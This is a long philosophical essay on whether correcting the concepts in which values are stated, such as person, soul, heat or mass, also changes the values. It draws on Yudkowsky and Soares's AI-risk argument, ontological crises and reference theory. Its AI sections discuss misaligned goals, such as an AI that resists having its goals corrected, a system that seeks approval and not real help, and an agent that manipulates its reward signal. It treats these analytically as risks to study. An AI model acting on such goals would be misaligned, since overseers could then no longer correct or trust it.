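# Values expressed in world-model concepts and what happens when those concepts are corrected

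## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values

People express their values in terms such as person, harm, death and welfare, and those terms belong to a picture of the world that can be wrong. Suppose a woman holds that one must never harm a person, and assumes that everything either is a person or isn't. She then learns from embryology that an embryo grows into an infant without any single step at which a person plainly appears, and from neurology that dementia can take away memory and awareness so gradually that no day clearly marks the end of the person. Nobody has argued her out of her concern about harm, but because "person" has no sharp boundary, her rule doesn't settle some cases. She will have to draw a line somewhere, let personhood come in degrees, or replace it with another notion, such as that of a being that can suffer.

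When someone learns that a concept she used to express a value is wrong, the facts that corrected the concept may also show her what to care about from now on. In that case, reality corrects values much as it corrects beliefs, by way of concepts. Or the facts may only undermine her old rule, leaving several new versions that fit everything she knows. Philosophers, doctors and judges have all faced forms of this problem. It also matters in the debate about AI, because a well-known argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous relies on the claim that reality corrects an agent's beliefs but not its values.

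### World models and utility functions

A *world model* is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict what it will observe. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of things and properties that exist according to it. These are persons and harms in the woman's case, and atoms and forces in a physicist's. A *terminal value* is something an agent values for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with orange juice. Someone who likes the taste values the juice terminally, but opens the car door on the way to the shop only to get the juice.

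A *utility function* is a rule that gives each state of a world model a number for how good that state is. In standard decision theory an agent combines it with the world model by choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

The world model gives the probability *P* of reaching state *s* if the agent does *a*, and the utility function gives the numbers *U*. In this textbook picture, learning changes only *P*. If the shopper learns that the juice aisle is empty, *P* changes and the trip is no longer worth making, but *U* stays the same because the shopper likes juice as much as before.

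### The argument from AI risk

Yudkowsky first stated the argument in 2022, as item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI that surpasses human ability. The list is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument's steps are roughly as follows.

1. An agent with a false belief makes predictions that fail.
2. Beliefs are entangled, meaning that an error in one produces detectable errors in others.
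3. A goal makes no predictions that could fail, and an agent could have a different goal while all its beliefs stayed as they are.
4. So training and experience push beliefs towards one answer and leave values free.

Neural network training shows how failed predictions can correct beliefs. The network predicts something, the training program computes a number (the loss) for how far off the prediction was, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce that number. False beliefs that affect predictions raise the loss, as do faulty habits of forming beliefs, and the next adjustments work against them. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". He thinks the question of what the environment is like has something like a single answer, or one small family of answers, and that even a crude optimisation process will drive a system to it.

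Failed predictions alone would not correct every false belief, because an agent might hold a false belief about something it never has occasion to predict. Entanglement is supposed to solve this problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist may know immediately that this is false because the rock is the wrong kind or isn't worn enough. The liar had no way of knowing which details would expose the lie.

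*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, uses the example of a flat Earth. A developer might train an immature AI to believe the Earth is flat by controlling what it reads. To preserve that belief as the AI improves, though, the developer would also have to keep it from learning about ships on the horizon, the orbits of the planets, and the shadows Eratosthenes used to work out the Earth's circumference. Deleting the true belief would not help for long either. A scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it through general habits of noticing anomalies and following them up. Even a small anomaly can be enough, as when a tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein see that Newton's physics was wrong.

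Entanglement comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky granted from the start. By his figure, a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and no astronomer will ever learn from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise allow that some far-future engineer could build an excellent predictor that keeps one false belief, but they deny that anyone could with present tools. The claim that reality corrects beliefs is therefore strong for densely connected beliefs, such as the shape of the Earth, and weak for isolated facts. That seems good enough for their purposes, since the knowledge that would make an AI powerful is mostly densely connected.

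### Goals as an exchangeable part

The claim about goals is that values are a separate module, which could be replaced without changing the rest. In the formula for expected utility, one can replace the utility function *U* with another function *U′* and leave every probability unchanged.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), contains the fullest defence of this claim. The orthogonality thesis is that agents of any level of intelligence can have any kind of goal. The entry starts from David Hume's remark that writers on morality move from sentences about what *is* to sentences about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plans would produce many. Both are questions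 of fact, and answering them requires no "ought". A human whom rich aliens paid a million dollars per paperclip would ask the same questions and could answer them equally well.

In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. In a different mind, the calculations that person uses to produce cubes could drive action directly, without the goal of feeding a family. Such a mind could understand human morality well enough to ace a written ethics exam and still go on making cubes.

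Arbital has a good reply to the objection that this argument would make false beliefs as secure as strange goals. The objection is that a suitably different mind would judge that 2 + 2 = 5, and that someone who thinks the sky is green will not want to become someone who thinks it is blue. Arbital replies that an agent that understands how different possible worlds would give its sensors different readings has a reason to look at the sensors and revise its beliefs, whatever it wants. But an agent that wants paperclips has no such reason to let a reading decide whether it keeps wanting them, because it expects that policy to lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders and opposes them now. The argument depends mostly on this asymmetry, since the number of possible minds, which the entry also cites, would support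 odd beliefs about as well as odd goals.

Orthogonality is only a thesis about which agents are possible, and the AI risk argument needs a claim about which agents training will produce. A developer can penalise a system for acting on bad preferences, and gradient descent will then work against those preferences as it does against false beliefs. Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that reality "doesn't hit back" covers only systems whose behaviour fits the loss function on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. If a system that wants to help its users and one that wants their approval behave alike in every training case, training cannot distinguish them. Two world models can also agree on all the training data, but if their predictions later differ, new observations will provide evidence against the worse model. They will provide nothing comparable against the worse goal. This is what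 Yudkowsky means when he writes that the choice of a utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom".

Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped early humans around one standard, inclusive reproductive fitness (roughly, success in passing on copies of one's genes). Their descendants learned enough to land on the Moon, and also invented contraception. Their abilities carried over to new conditions without their fidelity to the standard. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment in AI as well, and adds in item 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core while alignment has none. The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but it is a single case, and he says it is the only one available. He asserts more than he argues that alignment lacks a simple core.

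### Cheesecakes and biology experiments

The more recent statement, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, moves from training to how an AI examines itself. An AI that keeps making overconfident and wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix whatever causes the errors, because good predictions help with almost any goal. Suppose the AI also wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. It correctly observes that having this goal leads to 300-metre cheesecakes, an excellent result by the only standard it has, so the goal is "self-endorsing". A human may see both the bad predictions and the goal as defects, but the AI would count only the predictions as one. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, concludes more generally that an AI will fix what it currently counts as a flaw, and that if it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably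 doesn't care about coming to care either.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people don't separate beliefs from values so neatly. Someone who has driven the same road to the shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away, so that a means has partly become an end. People who were once indifferent to slavery because the enslaved were not of their tribe have come to think that it matters, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as an apparent change in what those people ultimately cared about. They also note that decision theory allows for an agent that is unsure of its own utility function and revises its estimate as it learns. To them, all this suggests that AIs will be messy in their own ways, and gives no reason to expect those ways to be human. That may be right, but the clean division between *P* and *U* still describes an idealised agent, and humans, the only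 general intelligence anyone has been able to study for long, do not fit it well.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI could quite possibly revise even its final goal as it learns more about the world. The prevailing view is that an agent cannot rationally change its final goal, since the change would be bad for that goal. Totschnig thinks this view depends on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are.

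### Goals in the vocabulary of beliefs

In the formula for expected utility, the probabilities *P* and the utilities *U* are defined over the same states *s*, which come from the agent's current world model. The agent can replace *U* and keep *P* without damage. But when it discards its world model for a better one, *P* ranges over new states to which *U* assigns no numbers. Because goals are defined using the same concepts as beliefs, a deep enough correction of the beliefs must affect the goals too.

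De Blanc (2011) introduced the term *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for the state of an agent whose goal is not well defined in its new ontology. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms may not be clearly defined in that model, or may not appear in it at all, and the agent cannot plan until it has decided what its goal now means. People go through something similar. In the example from LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry, a believer loses faith in God and has to rebuild preferences that came from the old view of life.

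*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) gives an example that bears more directly on the AI risk argument. Programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to increase compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. The ordinary correction of beliefs, on which the argument relies, has removed the thing the goal was about without any outside interference.

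A goal stated in terms that no discovery will overturn would be stable, but two proposals for doing this give up what people wanted from the goal. De Blanc considers defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises a reward signal. He finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate. Tegmark considers physical quantities such as energy and entropy. Goals in those terms would stay well defined, but he sees no reason to think that any of them would be good for humanity.

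The cheesecake example seems to avoid this problem mainly because the concept "cheesecake" is unlikely to need revision. The AI has to work out whether its goal leads to cheesecakes, but never what counts as one. If the goal were instead defined in terms of "person" or "soul", the test of self-endorsement would give less guidance. Correcting the concept may leave several readings of the goal, and an AI that settled on any one of them could endorse it afterward.

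Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, takes the objection much further, arguing that humans survive ontological crises because their values are loose and divided, and that any mind capable of pioneering science must also be open to value drift. A paperclip maximiser whose goal could not drift would then be unable to make dangerous discoveries. But this follows only if there is no orderly method for carrying a fixed goal from one world model to the next, and de Blanc's paper is an attempt to devise one.

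Three answers to the objection are possible. The first is that correction leaves values unchanged, and the agent only describes what it always cared about in new words. The second is that the facts determine the new value, so anyone who fully understands how persons come into being and fade away will see what the rule against harming them must now require. The third is that correction changes values but does not settle what replaces them. On this view, the woman who learned embryology cannot keep her rule as it was, and new facts may rule out some replacements, but more than one will remain once all the facts are known.

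## How a value depends on the concepts in which it is stated

When a belief turns out to be false, the effect on a person's values depends on how she was using the belief. She may have relied on it to work out how to get something she wants, or to conclude that the thing was available. She may have used a concept from it to define what she wants. Or it may have been her reason for thinking the thing worth wanting.

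### Means, object and authority

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that a passion doesn't represent anything and so can't contradict any truth. A passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases: when it presupposes an object that doesn't exist, and when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the mistake is strictly in the judgment. In his example, he longs for a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that it won't. If a preference involves no such mistake, Hume holds that it isn't contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

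Hume wanted the fruit for its taste, and he likes good fruit as much as before, so the fact that ended his longing did not change what he values. Similarly, a child may come home from school looking forward to the cake his mother promised to bake and find that she was too busy to make it. He is disappointed because he still wants cake, and he may decide to bake one himself. As with the shopper and the empty juice aisle, the correction changes his plans but not his values.

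Hume's first case also covers harder examples. Suppose a woman wants the spirits of her ancestors to be happy, and comes to believe that there are no spirits. One could treat her like the child and say that she would still want any spirits to be happy, but there aren't any. That seems reasonable if the wish was minor. If she had built much of her life around it, she will probably want to know whether anything in the world as she now understands it deserves the same care, such as the memory of the dead or the projects they left unfinished. The child doesn't face this question, because he still knows what a cake is and how to get one. The object of the woman's value was a concept, and correcting that concept has changed what the value is about, or at least left her unsure what it is about.

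The same belief may also have given other values their authority. Suppose she was honest in business because she believed the ancestors required it. When she stops believing in them, she still knows what honesty is and how to practise it, but she has lost her reason for thinking it matters. The usual example is doing what God commands. On a divine-command view, certain acts are good because God wills them, whereas cake is good to eat whether or not there is any in the kitchen, and a believer can't replace God as the child can replace the cake.

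Some believers may value only obedience for its own sake and treat honesty as a means of obeying. Others care about honesty directly and rely on God or the ancestors to explain why they should. What happens to their honesty if they stop believing that explanation is a separate question.

### The pointers problem

Many values are about concepts, because people care about many things they never observe. For example, people infer another person's happiness from smiles and words. This makes happiness a *latent variable*, a quantity in a world model that an agent infers and never observes. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables in people's own world models. This makes it hard even to say what an AI would have to learn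 to know human values.

He begins with an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, most likely in news broadcasts, she ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned what affects her estimate of how good a world is, but she cares about the victims whether or not she hears of them.

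Even if an AI goes by the actual state of the world instead of anyone's estimate of it, it has to describe that state in some vocabulary, and the concepts in which a person states her values may not fit. For example, a man who values the happiness of ghosts wants them really to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely thinking they were. But ghosts don't exist, so no accurate description of the world includes the quantity he wants to increase.

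Wentworth sets the problem out for an idealised person who always maximises expected utility. If *M* is her world model and *X* stands for the variables in it, she picks the action *a* that maximises

$$E_M[\,U(X) \mid do(a)\,]$$

Here *do(a)* means that she brings *a* about, and the subscript means that the probabilities come from *M*. *U* takes the variables *X* as inputs, and most of them are latent. An AI with a better model *M′* may have different variables, and *U* assigns no numbers to those. The AI can apply *U* if it plans with *M*, but it will predict badly. It will predict well if it plans with *M′*, but then it may have nothing to apply *U* to. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world or in *M′*, if any, correspond to the variables in *M*, and to say what "correspond" means. It resembles de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the two models belong to a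 person and a machine instead of to one agent at different times.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem. People can't work out all the consequences, and they may wrongly predict the ones they do consider. Their models may not include some actions, just as a premodern thinker's model would not have included genetic engineering. Watching what people do also has limits, because someone may care about strangers her actions will never affect, and none of her choices will reveal that.

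Waiting may not reveal whether a person got what he wanted, either. In later notes on the essay, Wentworth imagines paying a company to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If somebody removed the plaque just before launch, he might never find out, but he still wouldn't have got what he wanted.

Unlike "ghost", the latent variable "tree" corresponds to a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise this pattern. His argument therefore shows that a value may turn out to refer to nothing real when someone adopts a better model, but not how many human values this would affect.

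A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* objects that people are learners who start with many hypotheses about the world rather than a single fixed model, so a value that applied under every hypothesis would survive the discovery that some of them were false. This helps explain why most learning leaves values unchanged. But the reviewer's proposal keeps fixed the basic model that gives the value its meaning, and allows only hypotheses that refine it. A discovery that overturned the basic model would seem to raise the problem again.

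### A gear that turns once a minute

People debating AI values have tested these ideas on a deliberately dull example. Someone wants a particular gear in a large machine to turn once a minute, and wants this for its own sake.

Suppose she first learns how the rest of the machine works and what the gear contributes to it. Her account of how the gear moves is still accurate. She doesn't have to change what she wants or how she plans to achieve it.

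Now suppose she cared about the gear that drives the piston, and she finds that she has been tending the wrong one. She switches to the other gear, which changes her plan but not what she cares about. She is like someone who is about to send money to a friend and notices that the account number belongs to a stranger.

Wear is a harder case. Suppose the gear's teeth are wearing down and a mechanic offers to replace it with an exact copy. "This gear" could mean a particular piece of metal or whatever fills a particular role in the machine, and the machine's owner had no need to distinguish them while one piece of metal filled the role. Now she should refuse the copy and carefully maintain the old gear if she cares about the metal, but accept the copy if she cares about the role. The object of her value has changed, or at least become more definite, and her plan depends on which of the two it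 now is.

The first reading would be even harder if the gear repaired itself by constantly replacing its atoms, because there would be no clear line between this gear and the next. She might then settle on the role, partly because it is simpler to specify.

People disagree about whether that would be a change of value. On one view, she can only guess at her own values, and the mechanic's offer merely led her to a better guess. This is right only if something about her favoured the role before the question came up. That may be true of some people, but the example doesn't guarantee it. If nothing did, she made a choice. In either case, she couldn't learn which reading to adopt by studying the machine further.

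Finally she learns about relativity. A gear that takes 60 seconds to turn by a clock beside it takes 75 seconds according to an observer passing at three-fifths of the speed of light. "Once a minute" is therefore a relation between the gear and a frame of reference, and she has to name a frame to state her wish completely. This correction changes the object of her wish but not her plan, because nobody in the workshop moves fast enough for the difference to matter. A person can therefore hold a concept that needs correcting for a long time before the correction affects anything they do.

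Both sides of the debate admit that the example is contrived. They also agree that a value need not change if the agent already models its object correctly and the value conflicts with no other. They disagree only about how often both conditions hold, and most of what people value is more complicated than a gear.

### Cruelty and the division between fact and value

We can describe a gear without approving or disapproving of it, but we may not be able to describe cruelty that way. Since Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985, philosophers have called concepts such as *cruel*, *generous* and *rude* "thick", because they seem to combine an evaluation with a description. "Thin" concepts such as *good* and *wrong* seem to express little more than an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, which Pekka Väyrynen revised in 2025, gives selfishness as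 an example. Calling an act selfish normally means criticising it, but many bad acts aren't selfish, because a selfish act must give the agent's own interests some priority over other people's.

Thick concepts such as "cruel" test *modularity*, the claim that values are a separate module. The simplest way for modularity to hold for "cruel" would be if the concept divided into a description, which belongs in the world model, and a negative evaluation, which belongs in the utility function. R. M. Hare analyzed such concepts in roughly this way in the 1950s. On this analysis, a machine that didn't mind cruelty could keep the description and drop the evaluation.

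John McDowell argued in 1981 that a moral term can't always be divided into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. He imagines an outsider studying how a community uses one of its moral terms. If the term has a purely descriptive part that covers exactly the same acts, the outsider should be able to learn that part and predict how the community will apply the term to new acts, without trying to understand what its members admire or condemn in them.

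McDowell finds it implausible that we could always identify what a value concept covers without using the concept itself. A beating and a cutting remark can both be cruel, and it is hard to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty. Hilary Putnam drew on the same argument in 2002, in his case against a sharp division between facts and values.

McDowell's argument threatens modularity less than it seems to. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes McDowell granting that the outsider need not share the community's admiration, but only try to make sense of it. So a machine could learn to apply "cruel" as well as any human by understanding why people mind cruelty, and still not mind it, like Yudkowsky and Soares's cube-maker. If McDowell is right, a world model must include some grasp of human concerns to contain the category "cruel",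 but one could replace the utility function and leave that grasp in place.

Critics dispute even the more limited conclusion. Simon Blackburn thinks that, strictly speaking, there are no thick concepts, only words to which people attach attitudes that can vary with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, for example, that rudeness is sometimes neutral or even called for. In Blomberg's reconstruction, Blackburn also denies that people who apply a moral concept consistently must be responding to a single natural kind. They may react alike to acts that otherwise have little in common.

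Väyrynen distinguishes what a word means from what people use it to communicate. Someone who doesn't know that "brutal" conveys disapproval will miss the point of "Waterboarding is brutal", but Väyrynen denies that this makes disapproval part of the word's meaning. "Lewd" seems to support his view. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word can agree that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. They may avoid the word or put it in scare quotes without losing the concept.

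One can also accept McDowell's point about the outsider and still divide the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephan Burton's proposal that "selfish" means, roughly, bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Someone who benefits himself when he could have given the same benefit to each of two other people may not be selfish, though he might be if there were seven. On this proposal the concept has two parts, but a person who knew only the descriptive part, putting oneself first, couldn't predict which acts count as selfish.

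The opposite view, that thick concepts are irreducible, also has a drawback. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who holds it must accept radical particularism, which is roughly the view that no feature of an act, such as causing pain, has to count the same way in every case.

Blomberg concludes that McDowell's argument is remarkably weak for one cited so often by philosophers, partly because it relies on a contestable intuition about the outsider. On Blackburn's and Väyrynen's views, modularity is straightforward, since a human and a machine can share a category and differ in their attitude to it. When a discovery changes the description, people still have to decide whether their old attitude should apply to the new description. On McDowell's and Putnam's view, evaluation helps determine which acts a word covers, so descriptive discoveries alone can't produce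 a revised concept of cruelty. Facts could still produce one if some facts are evaluative, as defenders of this view usually believe.

### Categories that depend on liking

Human brains may not separate description from evaluation when they form concepts, even if philosophers can separate them when they analyse a word. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues this in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). *Valence* is his term for a brain signal that marks a thought or plan as good or bad, which the brain uses to decide whether to keep it. Byrnes proposes that the brain also treats valence as sense data, like sights, sounds and hunger, and tries to predict it.

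He pictures concepts as clusters in a space with an axis for each way things can differ, including valence. Valence matters little for "bird", since people can like one bird and dislike another without doubting that both are birds, but it matters a great deal for "contamination" or "cult". Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Two people with opposite feelings about religion may use the word for different clusters and so misunderstand each other. It can be hard to keep one's general opinion of a ballet dancer from affecting even one's judgment of his talent.

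Byrnes thinks this tendency is partly useful. Brains build world models in order to make decisions, and grouping things by how good or bad they are helps with that. Good qualities also tend to go together, so a general impression of someone can be real, if weak, evidence about them. When people need to describe the world independently of how they feel about it, they can partly correct for the tendency through habits of thought and scientific method.

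The theory is plausible, but there is fairly little evidence for it. Byrnes relies mainly on everyday examples, and the main experiment he discusses can be interpreted in more than one way. In 2000 Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to rate a technology as either low in risk and high in benefit or the reverse, especially under time pressure, and reading a short text about the benefits also shifted their ratings of the risks. A general feeling about the technology seems to have influenced their factual judgments, but Byrnes himself suggests that some people understood a question about benefits as a question about whether the technology was good overall.

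If Byrnes is right, modularity does not describe how human minds develop. Replacing *U* would leave *P* unchanged at first, but the person would then begin to sort things differently, and in time *P* would range over different states. Byrnes also expects desires to influence beliefs to some extent in any highly capable AI, though he thinks such a system would probably learn habits that counteract the distortions.

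His account also implies that a category can change even when nobody has learned anything new about its members. For example, a man who stops disliking a religious group may stop calling it a cult and believe he has corrected a factual mistake.

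## What correction does to a concept, and whether the world picks its successor

When people learn something new about the members of a category, they may keep the category under a better description, divide it, or abandon it. These are *concept corrections*, changes that evidence or argument forces on a world model's concepts. A *successor concept* is a concept in the new model that could take over the old concept's role in a value. A correction may leave one obvious successor, several, or none.

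### Counting the successors

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) suggests a way to count them. Lewis treats a term from a theory as a name for whatever fills a certain role:

$$t = \text{the one } x \text{ such that } T(x)$$

Here *T(x)* means that *x* has the properties the theory ascribes to *t*. People can understand such a definition before they know what fills the role, as a detective can talk about "the burglar" before she has a suspect.

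In a *reduction*, one thing turns out to fill the concept's role. People knew heat as whatever passes from hot things to cold ones, melts ice and makes thermometers rise. Nineteenth-century physicists found that the energy of moving molecules does all this. Given the definition, it follows without any further decision that heat is molecular motion, which is why Lewis says reduction is sometimes "unavoidable". The old concept has one successor, or nearly one. Physicists now distinguish a body's temperature, which in a simple gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' motion, from the energy that passes between bodies, while everyday talk of heat covers both.

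In an *elimination*, nothing does everything people expected of the old thing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, until Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things take up oxygen. Lavoisier explained heat by caloric, a weightless fluid that nobody could create or destroy. But friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, so there is no such fluid. Someone who valued the old thing might still find several candidates that each do part of its job, like the woman who cared about her ancestors' spirits and turned to their memory or their unfinished projects.

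The same physics reduced the concept of heat and eliminated the concept of caloric. Physicists could keep the word "heat" because being a fluid had never been essential to it, whereas caloric was by definition a fluid. So whether a discovery reduces or eliminates a concept depends partly on which beliefs people had built into it.

In a *split*, more than one thing fills the role. In 1846 the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite, a stone that Chinese carvers made into jade objects. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* recounts that many more jade objects reached Europe after British and French troops sacked the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860. Damour found that the intensely green ones were chemically different from nephrite, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite. People could then have used "jade" for nephrite alone, for jadeite alone, for both minerals or for neither.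 They eventually used it for both.

Finally, a new case may show that people never drew a boundary where they now need one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility *open texture* in 1945. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but gives off a new sort of radiation. In his view, the meaning of "gold" doesn't settle whether this is gold, because nobody had such a case in mind. Something similar happened to "mother" when doctors learned to transfer embryos. The word could now apply to the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child, both or neither. This differs from ordinary vagueness, because no smooth series of cases leads from mothers to non-mothers.

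Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds* takes an example from the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances, which chemists could tell apart by atomic weight but not by chemical analysis. Ordinary lead had an atomic weight of 207.1, while the end product of radium's decay, then called Radium G, had a predicted weight of 206.0. Soddy predicted that Radium G would be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell believed it was a different element that chemists couldn't separate from lead. Chemists could also have decided that "lead" named a mixture and was unsuitable as the name of an element.

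For about a decade chemists spoke both of isotopes of one element and of several isotopic elements, until the first usage prevailed. Schloeder finds no trace of a debate about what lead "really" was. Chemists knew the relevant facts about Radium G, had at least three ways to classify it, and apparently chose the most convenient one.

### Reference to a hidden nature

Where several successors remain, a theory of reference might still show that one of them is right. Such a theory explains what connects a word to the things it is about. According to the *causal theory*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, speakers can refer to gold without any correct description of it. Somebody points to samples and names "that kind of thing", and other speakers pick up the word and pass it on. The word then refers to whatever shares the hidden nature of the samples. For gold, this is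 having atomic number 79, even though people talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

Putnam (1973) argued against the assumption that a speaker's state of mind determines what her words refer to. In his best-known example, the lakes of a planet called Twin Earth contain a liquid that seems just like water but isn't H₂O. Philosophers of language have mostly agreed that this liquid isn't water, although it fits the description competent speakers associate with "water". Ordinary usage is less uniform. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) discusses experimental evidence that some words for natural kinds refer partly by description and partly without it.

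The theory explains how people can be badly wrong about something and still be talking about it. Medieval scholars had false beliefs about magnets, and those beliefs could only be about magnets if the scholars' word already referred to magnets. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, notes that philosophers also hoped the theory would show how science makes progress. If older and newer chemists mean different things by "gold", it is hard to say that the newer chemists know more about the same substance.

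If the causal theory is right, the world determines which concept succeeds the old one. A Roman who wanted gold already wanted element 79, and a chemist could have told him which of his coins contained it. The answer might have surprised him, but he would not have had to decide what counted as gold.

This requires the samples to share one relevant hidden nature, but they share many. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made this objection famous as the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Suppose someone points to an echidna and names its kind. The animal is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, so something has to determine that she named it as an echidna.

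Devitt and Sterelny's solution was to put some description back into the theory. Someone who names a thing must think of it as an animal species, for instance, and the facts then determine which species the name refers to. P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher gave a more exact version. Speakers associate a word with samples, with foils they want to exclude, and with a set of recognisable properties. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each of the properties in each sample, and that no foil has. For gold, the properties might include softness and ductility, and the inner constitution that explains them is atomic number 79. So the facts determine that "gold" refers to element 79, but only after speakers have settled which properties they want explained and what they want to exclude.

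Max Deutsch has tried to explain how a word gets its referent without relying on a description. Hot acid may break a glass beaker because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Similarly, if Adam meets an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", Deutsch thinks he speaks because the animal is an elephant and not because it is loud, so the word refers to elephants. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that an event has many causes. The beaker's shape, the thickness of the glass and the pressure in the room also helped to determine whether it broke. A broken beaker can have several causes, but a word needs a single referent. People do call a candle "the" cause of a house fire and treat the oxygen in the room as background, but which condition they single out depends on their interests. Papic seems to be right, and if so, the appeal to causes brings back the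 speaker's point of view, which it was supposed to remove.

Putnam himself accepted that what a word applies to depends partly on people's interests. He imagined finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have silicon-based chemistry, and said that whether they are tigers depends on the context.

### Newton's mass and Chinese jade

Words from well-developed sciences might be expected to do better, since their users say precisely what they mean. But in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) Hartry Field argued that nothing settled what Isaac Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativity theory contains two quantities that could be Newton's mass. One is *rest mass* (or proper mass), *m*₀, which doesn't depend on how fast a body moves. The other is *relativistic mass*, which grows with the body's speed *v*:

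$$m_R = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at three-fifths of the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass stays the same however fast it moves. Relativistic mass fits the first principle but changes with speed, while rest mass stays the same but gives the wrong momentum when multiplied by velocity. Field therefore saw no good reason to say that Newton was talking about one rather than the other. He also didn't want to say that Newton was talking about nothing, because much of what Newton said about mass was true.

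Field concluded that "mass" *partially referred* to both quantities. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The claim that a more massive body takes more force to accelerate in the same way is true. The claim that mass stays the same at every speed is neither true nor false. The claim that a single quantity stays the same at every speed and also gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity is false, because neither quantity does both. Relativity therefore ruled out Newton's full concept and left two successors. Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass because it is more convenient, but they did not discover that Newton meant rest mass.

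LaPorte argues more generally that when scientists announce that whales are not fish, they are refining an old meaning that left the matter open, not discovering that an old sentence was false all along. For example, some biologists concluded in 1996 that primates were more closely related to mice and rats than guinea pigs were. They said that guinea pigs are not rodents, though taxonomists have since classed them as rodents again. They could instead have said that primates are rodents, or that rodents are not a proper biological group. LaPorte thinks none of these three statements would have been a mistake about what people had always called rodents.

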